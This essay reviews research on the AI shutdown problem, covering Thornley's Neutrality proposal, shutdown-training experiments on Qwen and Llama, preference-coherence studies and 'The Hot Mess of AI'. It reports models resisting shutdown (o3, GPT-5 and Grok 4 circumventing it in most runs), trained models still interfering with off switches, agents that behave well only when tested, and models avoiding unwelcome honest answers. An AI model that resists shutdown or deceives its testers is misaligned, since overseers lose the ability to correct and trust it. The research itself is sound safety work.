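Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this reasoning needs further assumptions before it can support fears of human extinction. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Tampering would set back that goal, and the table does not include this loss. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on will turn out badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome may prefer to stop. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction would greatly hinder many of the goals an agent might have.

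These objections are weaker when the harm is smaller. Refusing benefits to people who earn 350 doesn't frustrate any of the benefit agent's goals, so the agent has no selfish reason to stop. The point about requests also holds only if the agent cares about what people want, and an agent with the wrong goal may not.

Mathematical arguments don't settle the matter either. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards make it best for the agent to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that what happens under most rearrangements reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. Developers don't pick rewards at random, but they could still mistakenly choose rewards that make avoiding shutdown the agent's best option.

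Thorstad reviews some experimental evidence on shutdown resistance. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour. That is reassuring about the models' motives, but it also means an agent can resist shutdown simply because it is trying to finish its work.

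### Incomplete preferences about shutdown

In 2015 Yudkowsky and three colleagues looked for a formula for an agent that would do useful work and still accept shutdown, but didn't find one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting online as EJT, attributes the failure to their assumption that the agent's preferences must be complete.

If the robot has complete preferences, making it indifferent between early shutdown and carrying on works for only one number of coins. If the robot finds early shutdown exactly as good as collecting 10 coins and being shut down late, it must prefer a late shutdown with 11 coins to early shutdown, and early shutdown to a late one with 9 coins. So it has a reason to prevent early shutdown when it expects 11 coins and to cause it when it expects 9.

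A lack of preference can persist through such changes, as it did for the person who couldn't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes after the same length of time. The robot would prefer 10 coins to 9 if shutdown comes late in both cases, and 4 to 3 if it comes early. But it would have no preference between any outcome with an early shutdown and any with a late one, and if it could choose when to be shut down, it would choose at random.

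Thornley shows that this pattern, together with some other conditions, implies Neutrality, a rule that the agent never accepts a loss to make one shutdown time more likely than another. In the table, tampering leaves the robot with one coin fewer whether shutdown comes early (3 instead of 4) or late (9 instead of 10). A neutral robot therefore leaves the switch alone, even though tampering would raise its average number of coins. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) compare such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment.

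The main reason to think that a capable agent would fill this gap in its preferences comes from money-pump arguments, in which an agent with such a gap accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off. But an agent can avoid those losses and keep the gap by following Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already refused.

### Training an agent to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues train this pattern with an unusual reward. The agent plays the same small game many times and can't remember how long its earlier rounds lasted. For collecting a coin of value c, it earns

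λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

In this formula, i is the number of the current round, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, and k is the number of lengths available. The highest total value of coins the agent could collect at that length is m, and λ is a number below 1, set to 0.9 in these experiments.

Dividing by m makes the maximum reward the same for short and long games before the λ factor is applied. The λ factor then penalises repetition. If the agent has chosen "short" three times and "long" once, the exponent in round five is 3 − 4/2 = 1 for another short game and 1 − 4/2 = −1 for a long one, so the short game's reward is multiplied by 0.9 and the long game's by about 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its choices, it can't alternate, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

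Thornley and colleagues first tried this reward on simple agents in a single grid of squares, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices between two lengths, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each half the time. Agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75, and ordinary agents scored close to 0. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

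A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to the small language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training used 2,048 written scenarios, each with a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. On new scenarios, Qwen chose a long option 99.5% of the time before training and 48.7% after. The trained model almost never chose a bad option.

The harder test used 500 scenarios like the one in the coin table. In each, the model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each possible length, and doing so raised its expected score. None of the training scenarios involved such gambles.

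| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Scenarios in which interfering was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but a 30% chance of interfering would be far too high for an off switch that matters. The control tests also show a limit of the rule. The trained Qwen was close to indifferent about interfering when it left its score unchanged, and usually interfered when doing so raised its score at every length. This is the behavior expected under Neutrality, which only forbids an agent from giving up score to influence shutdown. An agent that could earn extra coins by dismantling its off switch would still have a reason to do so. Llama became reluctant to interfere even in the control tests, which may be safer but wasn't the intended pattern.

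### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality hurts performance. A neutral agent in the grid would choose the longer game only half the time, however many more coins it could collect by staying on a little longer. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. The tax dodger treats jail as fixed, but it depends on whether they pay. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness compares an agent's performance only with what was possible in a game of the length it chose. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but experiments haven't yet tested this.

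The agent might also build agents that aren't neutral. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* accepts that the preference pattern alone doesn't rule this out. But an exact copy would be neutral too, and creating a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably take a new training process. A neutral agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to keep such a project secret, so people would be more likely to notice it.

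A more basic worry is that making an agent reliably neutral may be as hard as giving it the right goals. If so, neutrality is a poor safeguard against wrong goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because trainers can see exactly when an agent shut down, while people disagree about what counts as a good goal or as manipulation. This is plausible, but so far the evidence comes from small models and simple scenarios. Neutrality also doesn't improve an agent's goals. A neutral version of the benefit agent would still refuse people who earn 350 until somebody noticed and switched it off.

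### How coherent models' preferences are

These arguments matter more if AI systems become coherent as they improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices and checked how often those choices formed cycles. They found that larger, more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

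Ajayi and colleagues suspected that this test was too easy, because a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. They took outcomes from the same collection and expanded each into a ladder of seven statements, ordered from weakest to strongest. A ladder about religion, for instance, might run from a government that barely tolerates a minority faith to one that fully protects it. They had people and another model check the ladders, and kept 100.

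Each model then compared every statement on a ladder with each of 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. If a model chooses a statement over an alternative in half of the trials, it should choose a better version of that statement at least as often. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives seven rates, one for each statement on the ladder, and the model passes if the rate never falls as the statements get better. On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. But when they compared two statements from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they generally recognised the intended order.

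Letting a model reason before it answered mattered more than its size:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini version in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0% of the time. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM. Pass rates were lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom, subjects people disagree about.

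A case fails the test if the rate dips even slightly at any of the six steps between the seven statements. If each step had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, about 61% of cases would pass (0.92⁶), so the average result is compatible with models that usually move in the right direction. But a model also passes if its rates never change, for example by always rejecting every statement on the ladder. Ajayi and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, had notably flat rates. In the three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but lowered the share of cases with a clear upward trend, so part of the gain may come from more all-or-nothing choices.

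Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to the result of Mazeika and colleagues. They tested 20 models from ten providers and made each model start on the task it had chosen, so that its choice had a consequence. In one experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In another, they chose between work tasks from 44 occupations. Wang and colleagues then calculated the chance that a model's choices among three random options would form a cycle.

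On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this comes from position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or second. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenters randomise the order, each choice is effectively a coin toss. Three tosses have eight equally likely results, two of which are cycles, so this model would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Without the most strongly biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions and only −0.25 on the work tasks, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but removing a position bias is a much smaller change than acquiring a settled set of values.

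The two newer studies can both be right, because a model may rank very different things without cycles and still misorder small variations of one thing. Wang and colleagues also compared models over a much wider range of ability, while Ajayi and colleagues' clearest evidence on model size comes from three versions of GPT-5.4.

Neither study shows that coherent preferences are good ones. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues studied tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. On average, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. This preference is stable and shared by models from many companies, but users who need to hear bad news would be better off if the models didn't have it.

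### The Hot Mess of AI

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) studies coherence in models' mistakes rather than their preferences. It asks whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance rather than bias.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all recent models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, repairing software, and answering questions about the model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being disconnected. Each question usually received at least 30 answers. The score for each software repair recorded which automatic tests it passed, so failing the same tests every time counted as bias and failing different ones counted as variance.

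Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting each model's answers at the median length of its reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were substantially more scattered in the half with longer reasoning. Deliberately allowing models more reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4.

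Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. As the models grew, variance accounted for a smaller share of the error on easy questions, but on the hardest ones its share stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

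Averaging o4-mini's answer probabilities over several attempts made its errors less scattered. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 100 and variance is 300, variance makes up 75% of the error. Averaging 30 attempts would cut variance to 10, or about 9% of the error. An agent often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo a payment or a file deletion and try again.

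In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also argue that researchers should worry relatively more about training models to pursue the wrong goals.

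### Objections and a reply

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent has goals or beliefs that don't fit together, while this measure only describes how an agent's errors are spread. An agent that made a few tiny, random mistakes would score close to 1, even if it pursued its goals very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0 whenever that answer was wrong. Randomness can also be the best strategy, as in poker, where a predictable player loses. One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "error-consistency" across samples as a more precise one.

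Another objection is that the experiment may have found more varied answers with longer reasoning because of the question itself, not because reasoning makes models erratic. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one could support any of them. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation.

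Critics also said the paper overstated its results on model size and drew conclusions about superintelligent systems that its experiments couldn't support. They pointed out that companies are working hard to build agents that can carry out long projects, which requires coherence in the ordinary sense.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, accepted that the summary had been written too hastily and revised it, but he defended the paper itself. He argued that companies are trying to reduce errors, not to change how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance, so a model can become much better at long projects while its failures become more scattered. He also thinks that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, because trends in small models have often continued in larger ones. He expects that if an agent's departures from its training goal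 are mostly random, different copies of it won't keep pursuing the same wrong goal.

The reply answers the objection that the result contradicts the progress of AI agents, but it is less convincing about superintelligence. The link with reasoning length appeared in every setting, but the models are well over a year old, and the results on model size were mixed even then. Even if most of a system's errors are random, a rare but consistent error could also do great harm.

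### Why a low share of variance doesn't show safety

Because error-incoherence is a proportion, it doesn't show how large the error is. Here are four systems that estimate a quantity whose true value is 100:

| Output | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| Always 99 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 98 or 102, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
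| 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |

The best system in the table and one of the two worst both have a share of 0%. A developer who compared only the last column would therefore learn what kind of repair a system needs, but not how badly it needs one.

The calculation also depends on the target against which errors are measured. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They think the second gap was not serious in their own tasks. Where the objective is wrong, they expect this gap to dominate as models become more capable, because only the other errors shrink. The share of error from variance would then fall towards zero while the system became better at doing the wrong thing. Robodebt's bias would disappear from the figures if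 its errors were measured against its own averaging rule instead of what people owed.

A deceptive agent is even harder to detect this way. Sohl-Dickstein counts such an agent as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. But that bias exists only when the agent acts on its hidden goal. If it behaves well whenever it is tested, developers will calculate the share from its ordinary mistakes, which may be as random as any other agent's.
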